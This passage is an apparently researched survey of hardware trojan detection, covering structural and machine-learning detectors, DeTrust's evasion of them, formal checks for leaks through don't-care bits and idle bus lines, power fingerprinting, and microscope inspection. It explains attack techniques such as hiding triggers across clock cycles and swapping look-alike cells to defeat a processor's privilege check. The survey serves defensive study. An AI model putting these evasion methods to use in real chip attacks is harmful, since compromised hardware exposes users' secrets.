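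Heavily pipelined designs, which put flip-flops between small pieces of logic, also caused trouble because FANCI mostly did not analyse past a flip-flop. In one entry, the Columbia group immediately saw from the netlist that something was wrong but struggled to work out what the backdoor did.

Waksman and colleagues concluded that the contest had exposed deficiencies in FANCI's prototype but not in its algorithm. They were judging their own tool, and their conclusion was generous, because the barrier at flip-flops turned out to be enough for a systematic attack.

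### How DeTrust escaped both tools

DeTrust, published later in 2014, is a method for redesigning a trojan's trigger so that neither tool flags it. It works because both tools analyse the logic between flip-flops one block at a time.

DeTrust evades FANCI by spreading the trigger over several clock cycles, so no single block contains more than a few trigger inputs. A block that checks four bits gives each one a control value of 1/8, which is not unusual. To evade VeriTrust, it mixes the trigger with logic the chip needs for normal operation. Every signal entering a block then has a legitimate use, so VeriTrust cannot identify any of them as unnecessary.

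Zhang and colleagues put trojans of 148 to 184 gates into five circuits, the largest of which was a processor with about 143,000 gates. FANCI flagged none of the trojans at 0.001, the threshold its inventors recommended. Raising the threshold to around 0.1 exposed them but also flagged between 31% and 44% of the harmless wires, too many for the list to save an engineer much work.

To evaluate the tools that rely on tests, Zhang and colleagues adapted ten known trojans, seven of them from Trust-Hub, to the same processor. They used five of the processor's 17 test programs to design the trojans and the other 12 to evaluate the tools. No trigger fired during those 12 tests, and after all of them had run, neither UCI nor VeriTrust flagged any of the trojans. Both tools had flagged some trojans after the first few tests, but along with a very large number of harmless candidates.

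Defenders could treat flip-flops as plain wires and analyse several clock cycles together, which turns a 64-bit trigger that DeTrust has split up back into one large comparison with tiny control values. But Zhang and colleagues point out that the defender doesn't know how many cycles the trigger covers, and that the truth tables grow exponentially with each added cycle, until the task is as hard as verifying every state of the chip. They add that false alarms multiply, because ordinary inputs have less effect on an output several cycles later.

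They therefore suggest starting with what an attacker would want, such as the encryption unit. The defender would trace which logic can influence that unit and apply the extended analysis only there. They leave open how to decide which parts matter, and a defender who guesses wrong would never examine the trojan.

### Detectors that learn from examples

UCI, FANCI and VeriTrust each rely on a human-written definition of suspicious logic. Machine-learning detectors derive theirs from examples, usually Trust-Hub circuits in which every trojan gate is labeled. *An Enhanced Adaptive Graph Neural Network (AGNN) for Hardware Trojan Identification* (November 2026) still uses Trust-Hub. *TrojanLoC* (2025) uses a larger collection of more than 17,000 designs, covering four families of trojan, and identifies suspicious lines of code with language models trained on RTL.

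*Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* tests such detectors on individual gates, describing each gate by five numbers, including its distance from the nearest flip-flop and from the chip's inputs and outputs. The data come from 30 Trust-Hub circuits with about 158 normal gates for every trojan gate. On 11,392 test gates, the best detector, which uses a method called XGBoost, found 69% of the trojan gates, and 48% of the gates it flagged belonged to a trojan. These rates correspond to finding 50 of 72 trojan gates with 54 false alarms.

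The study divided the gates at random, so gates from the same trojan could end up in both the training and the test data. This makes the result weak evidence of how well the method detects unfamiliar trojans. SALTY, a detector based on a graph neural network, had a harder test, in which its developers repeatedly trained it on all but one family of benchmarks and tested it on the family left out. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* cites results in which SALTY found 98.47% of trojan gates and correctly cleared 98.14% of normal gates.

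Even with percentages this close to perfect, a detector flags many normal gates because a chip has so many of them. In a design of a million gates with a 150-gate trojan, an engineer would receive about 18,700 flagged gates at SALTY's rates, and fewer than 1% of them would belong to the trojan.

Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband (2026), in *ADVERSARIAL*, use no labelled examples. Their program converts a netlist into a network of AND gates and inverters, learns which connections are common in that design, and ranks the gates by how unusual their surroundings are. They tested it on designs with up to 9.87 million nodes, far more than in most earlier work. Given a random trojan gate and a random normal gate, the program ranks the trojan gate as more suspicious 84% of the time on average according to the results table, or 81% according to the paper's conclusion.

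On the largest design, an engineer who inspected the top 10% of the ranking would find 154 of the 171 trojan nodes, but would have to inspect 987,000 nodes. The results vary widely between circuits. In one small multiplier circuit, all the trojan gates ranked near the top. In a Trust-Hub circuit called s15850, the top 10% contained only 10% of the trojan gates, which is no better than choosing gates at random.

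The next table puts these figures on a common scale. It gives a rough sense of the size of the problem, but it can't be used to rank the detectors because they were tested on different circuits and trojans.

| Detector | Trojan gates found | False alarms per million gates |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine (older method, retested) | 71% | 35,000 |
| XGBoost | 69% | 4,700 |
| Random forest | 53% | 2,400 |
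| SALTY | 98% | 18,600 |
| Popryho and colleagues, top 10% of the largest design | 90% | 100,000 |

Finding one trojan gate may be enough to lead an engineer to the rest. In a circuit of 1,017 nodes, Popryho and colleagues' program ranked the first trojan gate 34th, so an engineer checking the list in order would find it quickly. But real chips also contain legitimate logic that looks odd, such as scan chains and circuits that switch off the clock to save power. The Trust-Hub circuits in their experiments had no test logic, so the program could raise more false alarms on a commercial design unless engineers filter out the test logic first.

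Other detectors only decide whether a whole circuit contains a trojan, so an engineer would still have to find it. One of them, HT-Pred, reached 98.95% accuracy on a collection in which about half the circuits were infected. If one design in a thousand were infected and the detector's error rate were the same for clean and infected designs, it would flag more than ten clean designs for every infected one.

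### An attacker who knows the detector

Benchmark scores are weak evidence of how well a tool detects trojans designed to evade it. The trojans in the Trust-Hub collection were not designed to evade FANCI or VeriTrust. Both tools had perfect scores on Trust-Hub, and DeTrust defeated both within eighteen months. The Trust-Hub trojans were also fairly easy to detect. Zhang and colleagues note that flagging lines of code that the tests never ran catches many of them, and that every one they examined had a trigger condition visible within a single block of logic.

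The same doubt applies to detectors that learn what normal logic looks like. Popryho and colleagues concede that a trojan with exactly the same structure as ordinary logic could in theory go undetected. They consider this impractical because the trojan must still connect to the rare signals it needs. They may be right for large trojans, but they did not test an attacker who adjusted a trojan after seeing how the detector ranked it. DeTrust had already shown how to mix a trigger with normal logic to evade a different detector.

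Some researchers now test detectors against trojans designed to evade them. *R-HTDetector* (2022) altered the gates of trojans to mislead a machine-learning detector, then trained the detector on altered examples. It reports that the retrained detector withstood these attacks without losing accuracy. This is better evidence than an ordinary benchmark score, but it covers only the kind of alteration used in the study. *TrojanGYM* (2026) goes further by having a language model insert trojans into RTL and adapt them to a detector's responses.

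A good score does show that carelessly designed trojans will probably be caught and that a careful attacker must do more work. That extra work may be modest, because the trojans that DeTrust hid from FANCI had fewer than 200 gates each, and the one in the processor took up 0.13% of the design.

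## Can a formal proof rule out extra behaviour?

If a detector relies on a sample of tests or on how a design's gates look, an attacker who knows the method can design a trojan to evade it. A formal proof covers every input, including the single value that activates a 64-bit trigger, so making the trigger rare doesn't help hide the trojan. Whether the proof rules out the trojan depends on which statement the engineer proves.

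### Comparing a design with a trusted one

If a defender has a complete trusted reference, a computer can in principle always determine whether a design ever behaves differently from it, because a digital circuit has a finite number of states.

Circuits without flip-flops are easier to compare because their outputs depend only on their current inputs. Finding an input on which two such circuits differ is NP-complete, and proving that none exists is coNP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Real comparisons are often much easier because the two circuits closely resemble each other. Fern compared near-identical versions of a processor with more than 300,000 gates, and each comparison took a few minutes.

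Flip-flops make the problem harder, because two circuits may agree for years before they differ. A design with *n* flip-flops has up to 2ⁿ states. If two designs with *n* and *m* flip-flops can ever produce different outputs, some input sequence of fewer than 2ⁿ + 2ᵐ cycles will expose the difference, so a search can stop there. Exposing a time bomb with a 64-bit counter can take about that many cycles. Deciding whether two such designs are equivalent is PSPACE-complete, so a computer can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the circuits, but probably not in polynomial time.

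Commercial tools usually avoid the harder problem by pairing each flip-flop in the RTL with one in the netlist. They treat each flip-flop's output as a free input and its input as an output to compare, so they only have to compare logic without memory. An equivalence check can therefore expose tampering during synthesis, because altered logic causes a mismatch and an added flip-flop has no counterpart in the RTL.

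The buyer of a ready-made block rarely has anything to compare it with, because the supplier wrote the only RTL. The buyer of a finished chip can't see the RTL or, as Hasan and colleagues point out, change the design to make checking easier. Encryption is a partial exception. The public AES standard defines every output bit, so a buyer could write a reference from it, whereas a processor manual leaves far more behaviour undefined.

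Without a reference, engineers have to specify the properties the design should have. Kunz, Stoffel and colleagues (2023) say in *Formal Security Verification of Hardware* that checking these properties can in principle detect trojans in the RTL, but requires a complete and correct specification of the whole design, including every peripheral. They note that many companies consider the effort prohibitive. Engineers also tend to write properties for one module at a time and miss problems in the communication between modules.

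Proving the properties also takes a lot of computation. Model checking explores every state that a design can reach. According to Kunz and colleagues, it can handle a few hundred state variables, while modules in current chips have hundreds of thousands. Bounded model checking can handle larger designs because it checks only a fixed number of cycles after a known starting state, usually the reset, so it misses a trojan that activates later.

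### Behaviour that the specification leaves open

Even a perfect check against the specification would miss some trojans. Fern illustrates this with a first-in, first-out (FIFO) queue, a small memory that returns items in the order they arrived. When another part of the chip sets the signal *read_enable* to 1 and the queue is not empty, the oldest item appears on the output, *read_data*. The specification doesn't define the output at other times. The queue could keep showing the last item read, but no such item exists before the first read.

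| *read_enable* | Queue | Required output | Output with trojan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | not empty | oldest item | oldest item |
| 1 | empty | none | secret data |
| 0 | either | none | secret data |

The trojan is a multiplexer that puts secret data on the output whenever nobody is reading from the queue. It needs no rare trigger, so methods that search for rarely used logic are unlikely to detect it. Every valid read returns the right item, and engineers have no reason to check the output at other times.

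Designers often leave such gaps deliberately. In RTL they can assign a signal the value X, which lets the synthesis program choose 0 or 1, whichever saves more gates. Engineers call such a bit a don't-care. The RTL then allows multiple circuits, and an equivalence checker accepts a netlist that matches any of them.

In one of Fern's examples, a two-bit control signal selects whether a small module passes on its input, inverts it or combines it with a secret key. The output for the fourth control value is a don't-care, and the trojan uses that value to output the key itself. A commercial equivalence checker, Cadence Conformal, correctly accepted the altered design both as RTL and as a netlist, because the original RTL permits it.

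Not every don't-care is useful to an attacker. Fern calls a don't-care bit *d* dangerous if some input sequence *T* makes its value visible from outside. If *O*(*T*, *d*) stands for the signals that the attacker can observe, the condition is

*O*(*T*, 0) ≠ *O*(*T*, 1) for at least one *T*.

To test this, an equivalence checker compares two copies of the design, one with *d* = 0 and the other with *d* = 1, while all other don't-cares can take either value. If the copies always agree, nobody can use *d* to leak anything. The fast version of the check ignores which states the design can reach, so it can flag harmless bits. In a second small example with six don't-care bits, it flagged five. Limiting the check to reachable states showed that the design never uses four of these, which left one dangerous bit.

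### A key on an unused output

Fern then analysed a published processor for elliptic-curve cryptography, which multiplies a point on a curve by a secret number, the key. The calculation passes through a series of states, and the output matters only at the end. In state 15, the designer had left several control bits as don't-cares, including the one that allows writing to a group of registers. One of those registers feeds an output, which therefore has no defined value in that state. Fern's trojan puts bits of the key on that output, and the final result is still correct.

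The design had 538 don't-care bits. The check cleared 231 of them and flagged 307, including the bits that Fern had found by hand and used for the trojan. Only 35 of the flagged bits were definitely dangerous. A code-analysis tool showed that the processor can never reach the assignments for another 39. An enable signal should block the remaining 233, but the tool couldn't confirm this.

The designer can remove the danger by giving these bits fixed values, at the cost of a slightly larger circuit.

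| Don't-care bits given fixed values | Number | Extra area, control module | Extra area, arithmetic module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely dangerous | 35 | 0.04% | – |
| All flagged | 307 | 1.80% | 3.87% |
| All | 538 | 8.00% | 3.87% |

The repair adds little overhead, but it assumes trojan-free RTL in which the gaps are marked with an X. It therefore protects a design house against later tampering, but not against a malicious designer, who would write the leak directly into the RTL and leave no X to analyse.

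### Messages in idle bus cycles

Fern used mutation testing to find unmarked gaps. In this method, a program makes small changes to a design and checks whether the tests detect them. If a change alters signals an attacker can see but no test detects it, it points to behaviour that nobody has specified or checked.

The design tested was a UART, a controller for serial communication, with 80 tests from a commercial tool vendor. The tests missed 110 of 1,183 changes, and 32 of those deserved a closer look. The three ranked most dangerous all affected the same line of code, which decides when the controller refreshes its output to the on-chip bus, the shared wiring between the chip's blocks. They made the controller refresh its output when no other block was reading it, which is harmless, and no test checked for this.

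Fern used this gap to build a trojan that put 32 bits of its own data on the bus during every write and every idle cycle. Adding one rule, that the output may change only after a reset or in response to a read, was enough to detect both the trojan and the three changes.

Buses in general offer this kind of opening. In AXI4, a widely used bus standard, a signal called VALID shows when the data lines carry a real message. When VALID is 0, the lines can have any value, so two tampered blocks can use them to exchange messages of their own. The blocks must also mark these messages, which they can do with a control signal that has no meaning while the bus is idle.

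In simulation, Fern used such a channel to send one block a copy of data meant for another. The bus was checked against more than 50 rules from ARM, the company behind the standard, and the trojan broke none of them. It increased the number of flip-flops and lookup tables (the basic logic units of a reprogrammable chip) by 0.4% to 3%, depending on the configuration, and did not slow the clock.

Fern also built a complete system on a chip with two ARM processor cores running Linux. The administrator copied data between two memory locations, using a controller that ordinary users couldn't operate. The tampered bus passed the data to a memory block that ordinary users could read, and a program without special privileges retrieved it. The tampering increased the number of flip-flops used in the programmable part of the chip by 0.9% and the number of lookup tables by 1.2%.

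One defence is to force every idle line to 0, but this means adding logic to hundreds of lines. Applying it only to the few control signals that could mark a hidden message takes less logic.

The alternative is to prove that values on idle lines have no effect. The engineer lists pairs of a signal *x* and a condition *C* under which the signal should not matter, such as the write data while VALID is 0. If *f*(*x*) is the design's output for a given value of *x*, a solver looks for two values *x*₀ and *x*₁ that satisfy

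*C* ∧ (*f*(*x*₀) ⊕ *f*(*x*₁)).

A solution means a supposedly meaningless value can influence the output. Fern ran this test on a small adder and on the UART, each with and without a trojan that received hidden messages. The test flagged the signals the trojans used and nothing in the clean designs. It took less than a second for the adder and under nine seconds for the UART. A version based on an ordinary equivalence checker worked for the adder but not for the UART, which stores the bus signals in flip-flops before using them.

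Both designs were small, with about 800 and 5,800 gates, and larger ones could also produce more false alarms. Even the trojan-free elliptic-curve processor let 35 meaningless bits reach its outputs, so a flag may only show where a trojan could be added. The list of pairs is a bigger weakness. A standard bus has a protocol document that specifies when each signal has a meaning, but a chip's internal signals have no such document. Fern, San and Cheng (2017), in *Detecting Hardware Trojans in Unspecified Functionality Through Solving Satisfiability Problems*, describe identifying the pairs as "still far from complete".

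### General prohibitions

Instead of listing everything a chip should do, an engineer can state a general prohibition, for example that a secret must never influence a public output. Non-interference makes this precise by comparing two runs. If the public inputs *u* are the same and only the secret changes from *s* to *s*′, the public outputs must stay the same:

*O*(*u*, *s*) = *O*(*u*, *s*′) for all *u*, *s* and *s*′.

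Information-flow tracking checks such rules by attaching a label to each secret bit and following the labels through the gates. For an AND gate with inputs *a* and *b*, whose labels *L*_a and *L*_b are 1 for secret data, the output's label is

*L*_out = (*L*_a ∧ *b*) ∨ (*L*_b ∧ *a*) ∨ (*L*_a ∧ *L*_b).

If *a* is secret and *b* is a public 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret is, so it gets no label. If *b* is 1, the output reveals *a* and gets the label. A solver can then try to prove that no labelled value reaches a public output. A proof covers every way of leaking the secret through that output, however rare the trigger. *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (Nahiyan, Sadi and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to blocks from outside suppliers.

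It is hard to specify exactly what a circuit must not do. An encryption circuit's output has to depend on the key, so a rule against the key affecting the output must make an exception for the encrypted text. A trojan that sends out the key in place of the encrypted text could then pass. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) add in *Design for Assurance* that information-flow proofs can catch trojans that leak secrets or overwrite protected memory, but may miss those that simply stop the chip from working. Such rules also don't cover leaks through power consumption unless someone models them.

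To reduce the dependence on hand-written rules, *Hardware Trojans detection through automatic properties extraction and formal verification* (2025) proposes deriving properties from the signals that switch in each clock cycle, so that the defender needs no golden reference.

In proof-carrying hardware, the supplier of a block delivers it with a formal proof that it meets agreed rules, and the buyer runs a program that checks the proof. The idea comes from proof-carrying code, in which software developers do the same for their programs. Behnam describes versions for both RTL and netlists. Checking a finished proof is usually much quicker than finding one, and the buyer doesn't have to trust the supplier, because a false proof fails the check. (This differs from having a chip supply a proof with each output, which certifies results one at a time.) However, the proof covers only the agreed rules,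 so a dishonest supplier can prove all of them truthfully and still add a trojan that breaks none.

### Two copies with different pasts

Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues (2023) found a prohibition that applies to a whole class of circuits and can be stated without describing what each circuit does. *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* considers accelerators, which are blocks that perform one kind of calculation for the rest of the chip. An accelerator is non-interfering if its result for one input doesn't depend on any earlier or later input. An AES circuit that receives a text and a key together is an example.

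A sequential trojan breaks this rule because it has to store something, such as how many encryptions have run or which texts have arrived. The method gives the same inputs to two copies of the design, and the solver can choose any starting state for each. For example, the trojan may be about to act in one copy and dormant in the other. If the copies then behave differently, the result depends on earlier activity. The length of the trigger sequence doesn't matter, because the solver can start at the end of it.

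The proof follows the inputs through the circuit one clock cycle at a time. Let *F*₁ be the set of flip-flops and outputs that the inputs reach after one cycle, *F*₂ the set they first reach after two, and so on. The solver proves that

1. if both copies receive equal inputs, *F*₁ is equal in both copies one cycle later;
2. if *F*ₖ is equal in both copies, *F*ₖ₊₁ is equal in both copies one cycle later.

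The procedure ends when the inputs reach nothing new. A final check lists any flip-flops or outputs that the inputs never reached.

Duque Antón and colleagues argue that this catches every sequential trojan visible in the RTL. If the payload affects a signal that the inputs also reach, one of the proofs fails. If it affects only other signals, the final check lists them. If it affects no flip-flop or output, it has no effect at the register-transfer level.

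The method found all 28 Trust-Hub trojans it was tested on, 25 in AES circuits and three in circuits for RSA, another encryption algorithm. Each proof took one to three seconds. One trojan waits for four particular texts in order and then leaks the key by increasing the chip's power consumption. The method doesn't model power, but it detected this trojan because the shift register used to raise consumption had different contents in the copies. Another trojan counts encryptions and then drains the battery. The inputs never reached its payload, so only the final check exposed it.

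The clean AES circuits caused no false alarms, the RSA circuits caused two, and a UART, tested as an extra, caused three. A false alarm occurs when a harmless signal depends on earlier computations. The engineer examines the signal and then tells the solver to assume that it is equal in both copies, so a mistake in that examination could let a trojan through.

The guarantee is strong for the effort it takes, but it does not cover a trojan that reacts to a single text with no memory of earlier ones. Such a trojan fires in both copies at once, so the comparison does not detect it. The team excluded three Trust-Hub circuits with such triggers and left them to other methods. More generally, the proof shows that the result is a fixed function of the current input, but not that the function is AES. The method also suits only blocks whose results should not depend on earlier inputs. An accelerator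 that stores a key from an earlier command would cause alarms even when working as intended, and almost everything a processor does depends on earlier instructions.

Duque Antón and colleagues left processors for future work, which Appold (2026) has since partly addressed. *Reliable Hardware Trojan Detection for RISC-V Processors using Formal Verification*, a talk from the car-parts supplier DENSO, presents properties that should expose any trojan that alters the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction. The solver proved all of them quickly. Appold also built a generic trojan model to prove that the set of properties has no gaps. Detecting a trojan that doesn't alter the program counter, such as one that only changes the privilege bit, would require further properties.

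### What is impossible

Formal verification can certify that a digital design has no extra functionality if a complete reference is available, because an equivalence check against it excludes every difference in digital behaviour. Without a reference, the Kaiserslautern method can still guarantee the absence of a class of trojans. *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness* comes close to the common view that verification cannot certify the absence of extra functionality, arguing that verification before manufacture has little chance of finding trojans because it mainly covers intended uses. That is a fair description of ordinary practice, but it is not true of digital designs in general.

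A formal proof cannot rule out extra behaviour that an incomplete specification allows. Suppose a design satisfies every property on a list, and the list allows some visible output to be either 0 or 1 in a situation that can occur. Someone could build a second design that is identical except that it outputs a bit of a secret key in that situation. The second design also satisfies the list, so any proof based on the list holds for both. A faster computer or a better solver would not help. The defender has to add a property that fixes the output or forbids the key from influencing it.

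If the list fixes every output in every situation that can occur, no such second design exists, and the list is a complete reference. Even a complete reference can be bad if, for example, someone has steered the specification towards a weak algorithm. A perfect proof would then confirm that the chip implements that algorithm correctly.

Sturton and colleagues' argument that nobody can recognise malice from the circuit alone also still holds. The Kaiserslautern method does not contradict it, because the user has to provide a very short specification stating that the block's past activity should not affect its later behaviour.

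For a complete modern chip, the practical obstacles probably matter more than the logical ones. Engineers would need a full specification of every block and of the communication between blocks, and solvers that can handle the result. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* says there is no established formal process for ensuring that hardware is trustworthy across the supply chain.

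### From the proof to the chip

A proof about RTL applies to a chip only if the chip behaves as the RTL file describes. The design house's later checks extend the result to the layout, but the foundry does its work after those checks. Kunz and colleagues therefore say that trojans added after the RTL is final need other measures.

Suppose a solver has proved for the RTL that a processor enters its privileged mode only through a reset or an exception. If the foundry then adds the A2 trojan, the attacker's program can enter that mode without either. The proof is still correct for the RTL, but it doesn't cover the circuit that the foundry added.

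The defender could photograph the finished chip, reconstruct its netlist and repeat the equivalence check, which would expose added digital gates. However, a netlist reconstructed from the wires and transistor shapes would show Becker and colleagues' always-one inverter as an ordinary inverter, so the check would pass. The check would also miss A2's capacitor, because a netlist of logic gates, like a digital simulator, does not represent intermediate voltages. Kunz and colleagues say formal verification of analog circuits is in its infancy, and warn that converting analog signals into digital ones creates enormously complex problems for a solver.

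Even when the foundry is honest, a proof about a design's logic can fail to hold on the chip, because it assumes that signals arrive on time. Hu and colleagues describe trojans whose trigger is a combination of values that cannot occur in normal operation, such as two related signals both being 1. A solver would correctly prove that the trigger never fires, and a full equivalence check would find no difference from the clean design. The attacker then runs the clock too fast, so that some signals arrive late and the trigger combination appears. On a reprogrammable chip shared by several users, an attacker can cause the same fault remotely by loading circuits that waste power and disturb the timing.

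Hu and colleagues search for such triggers by identifying lookup tables that never receive certain input combinations during testing, then using a solver to work out the trigger condition. They report that this detects both Trust-Hub trojans and trojans that use don't-cares. Ordinary designs also contain many combinations that never occur, so an engineer still has to decide which ones look malicious. The owner of a reprogrammable chip can then rewrite the suspicious lookup table so the trojan never activates, but a custom chip's logic is fixed once the foundry has made it.

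## Can measuring or imaging the finished chip reveal a trojan?

A proof about the RTL doesn't cover a circuit that the foundry adds later, so a buyer who distrusts the foundry has to examine the finished chips. An added circuit takes up space and usually draws a little power even while dormant. The buyer can therefore look for it with electrical instruments or a microscope, without knowing what triggers it.

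### Fingerprinting a batch of chips

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) took the power measurements that attackers use to extract encryption keys and adapted them to look for trojans:

1. Measure the power, temperature or electromagnetic radiation of a few chips from a batch while they run fixed inputs.
2. Open those chips and inspect them destructively to make sure they match the design.
3. Build a fingerprint from the measurements, a statistical profile of how genuine chips behave and how much they differ.
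4. Measure every other chip in the batch and flag any that don't fit the fingerprint.

The main obstacle is that genuine chips differ from one another. The signal from chip *i* at time *t* is roughly

*r*ᵢ(*t*) = *p*(*t*) + *v*ᵢ(*t*) + *n*(*t*) + *τ*(*t*),

where *p* is the signal expected from the design, *v*ᵢ is the deviation caused by manufacturing variation in that chip, *n* is measurement noise, and *τ* is the trojan's contribution, which is zero in a genuine chip. Averaging 10,000 measurements reduces the noise to a hundredth of its size. It does nothing to *v*ᵢ, which is the same every time. If chips typically differ by 5% in power and the trojan adds 0.01%, the trojan's effect is 500 times smaller than the normal spread, so comparing total power is hopeless. A fingerprint can still work if the two effects have different patterns. For example, leaky transistors raise a chip's current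 all the time, while a trojan may add current only in certain clock cycles.

In power simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the main circuit, down to about 0.01% of its size. They called these results preliminary and expected that finding smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to chip design.

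Because the floor is a percentage, a larger trojan can go undetected on a larger chip. The privilege backdoor in the Illinois malicious processor added 0.05% to the gate count, which put it above the floor. On a chip a hundred times larger, the same 959 gates would be well below it. A2 uses so little power that it would be far below the floor even on a small processor.

*Self-Referencing*, by Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, warns that variation between chips can easily hide a trojan's effect on the supply current, and that this problem has grown as transistors have shrunk. The paper proposes using each chip as its own reference. An attacker can also reduce the trojan's effect on the current. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan with power gating, a standard technique for cutting the supply to idle parts of a chip, and showed that fingerprinting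 could miss it while it was dormant.

Fingerprinting also depends on the destructive inspection in step 2. If that inspection misses a trojan that is in every chip, the trojan's power consumption becomes part of the fingerprint.

### Sensors that look at one part of the chip

A measurement of the whole chip's power combines the trojan's current with that of all the other circuits. Measuring a small area at a time makes the trojan a larger share of the signal. Electromagnetic probes can do this from outside the chip, but according to *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans*, most such methods still need a golden reference or a set of labelled examples.

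*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes sensors built into the chip, which can monitor it during use without an external probe. An earlier design used one coil over the whole chip and picked up too much noise. The programmable array gives a clearer signal and detects trojans almost as soon as they activate. However, the foundry also makes the sensors, so an attacker there could alter them.

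In *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans*, Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues (2019) aim a radio signal at the chip and measure the reflection. As transistors switch, they change the chip's electrical impedance, which changes the reflected signal. A dormant trojan can affect the impedance too, because its trigger is connected to signals that are still switching.

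Ashok, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning*, instead imaged the magnetic field across a chip. They opened the chip's package and laid a thin diamond, 4 mm across, on the silicon. Defects near the diamond's surface glow red under a green laser, and the microwave frequency that dims this glow depends on the local magnetic field. A camera records the glow while the microwave frequency changes. Averaging for one to five minutes produces an image of 600 by 600 pixels, each about 6 micrometres wide. Extra logic changes the image because it draws current through the chip's power wiring, which alters the magnetic field.

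The team tested this on a reprogrammable chip. They kept the original circuit in place and added trojans around it, much as a foundry would have to. A neural network reduced each image to a few numbers, and a clustering program grouped the images without labels showing which ones contained a trojan. The smallest trigger the method could detect took up 0.5% of the logic.

This is 50 times the detection limit that Agrawal and colleagues found in simulation, although the circuits were different. At 0.5%, the method would miss both attacks on the Illinois processor, and Fern's 64-bit trigger in an AES circuit would be at the limit. Ashok and colleagues also had to switch off unrelated parts of the chip, and they excluded analog and dopant trojans. They say the method needs no golden chip, but clustering can separate infected chips from clean ones only if the batch contains both.

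### Photographing 3.4 million cells

An inspector with a microscope can compare a chip directly with its layout, so manufacturing variation matters much less. The cost and accuracy of this comparison were hard to judge until Puschner, Moos and colleagues published a complete trial, *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They used four chips that Moos had designed during doctoral research, made in 90, 65, 40 and 28 nm processes.

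As Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, the team could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the design files instead. The inspectors received genuine chips and falsified layouts, and had to find the differences without knowing where they were. Each layout had ten changes at random positions. In four places it showed a filler cell, which contains no logic, where the chip had a working cell. In six places it showed the wrong kind of working cell. (One slide from the team's talk gives these two numbers the other way round, but the talk's results table and the later reanalysis both give six replaced cells per chip.)

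The inspectors ground and etched away the silicon from the back of the chip until they reached the lowest layer, which contains the cells. They took several thousand electron microscope images, stitched them together and corrected the distortion so that the result lined up with the layout. A program then cut out the image of each cell.

To find added cells, the program looked for vias, the small vertical metal connections that appear as bright dots, in the places marked as filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the layout.

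| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area (mm²) | 2.09 | 1.85 | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Hours of computation | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The program found 37 of the 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells, and the three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. It raised 517 false alarms, few enough for people to check by eye. Dust or debris affected 161 cells, and a clean room would prevent much of that. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair could hide a whole row of cells.

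This is strong evidence that inspectors can find added logic on a small chip, and most of the digital trojans a foundry might insert involve added logic. Larger chips would take much longer to image. The 28 nm chip needed about 37 hours per square millimetre, so at the same speed one microscope would need five months to image a 100 mm² processor. Imaging time also depends heavily on the microscope settings. For a 130 nm chip measuring 1.5 by 1.5 mm, University of Florida's *Lecture 11 Trojan Scanner* (2021) lists times from less than a minute to almost 31 days.

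Finding one altered cell is enough to expose a trojan, so the 50% detection rate for replaced cells at 28 nm may understate the chance of catching a trojan that replaces several. If each of six replaced cells had an independent 50% chance of escaping detection, all six would escape only 1.6% of the time. But the chances aren't independent when an attacker can choose cells that are hard to tell apart.

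### Cells with opposite logic that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues reanalysed the 2023 images to find out whether the misses at 28 nm came from poor pictures or from cells that really do look alike. They described each type of cell by the positions of its vias. To remove noise, they lined up 50 images of the same type and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. They then scored each pair of types as

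similarity = (vias that match) / (all vias in both cells).

For example, two OR cells with 16 vias in total, 12 of which line up, score 0.75. The team compared only cells that compute different functions and have the same width, so that one fits in the other's place.

| Process | Average similarity | Pairs with a score of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 0.35 | 1 |
| 65 nm | 0.37 | 0 |
| 40 nm | 0.37 | 1 |
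| 28 nm | 0.50 | 5 |

Most of the closest pairs have opposite logic. Four of the five identical pairs at 28 nm are an inverter and a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged. The fifth is an XOR gate and an XNOR gate, which give opposite outputs for the same inputs. At 40 nm, one of the identical cells always outputs 1 and the other always outputs 0.

The team also built a new detector from these via patterns. It flags a cell if another type fits the image better than the type named in the layout. On the original task, it found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the earlier program had missed. Dorschel and colleagues write that it also reduced false alarms on three of the four chips, but their table shows a reduction on only two. False alarms rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm, and from 6 to more than 5,000 at 65 nm, where the program misidentified bright spots in the images as vias.

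Even this detector missed most swaps within the five identical pairs at 28 nm. A sharper image of the same layer would not help much if the vias are in the same places. Imaging the dopants might separate some of the pairs, but doing so across a whole chip would cost more. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in finer processes, which is plausible because a tighter layout leaves less freedom in placing vias. However, they examined only one library, at 28 nm.

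To show what an attacker could do with such cells, the team laid out Ibex, an open-source processor core, in 65 nm and 28 nm processes. Three swaps between XNOR and XOR cells in the 65 nm layout, or two between inverters and buffers in the 28 nm layout, made the circuit that checks privileges always grant access. Any program could then read protected memory or change protected settings. The swaps required no new wiring because the connections of the old and new cells matched exactly.

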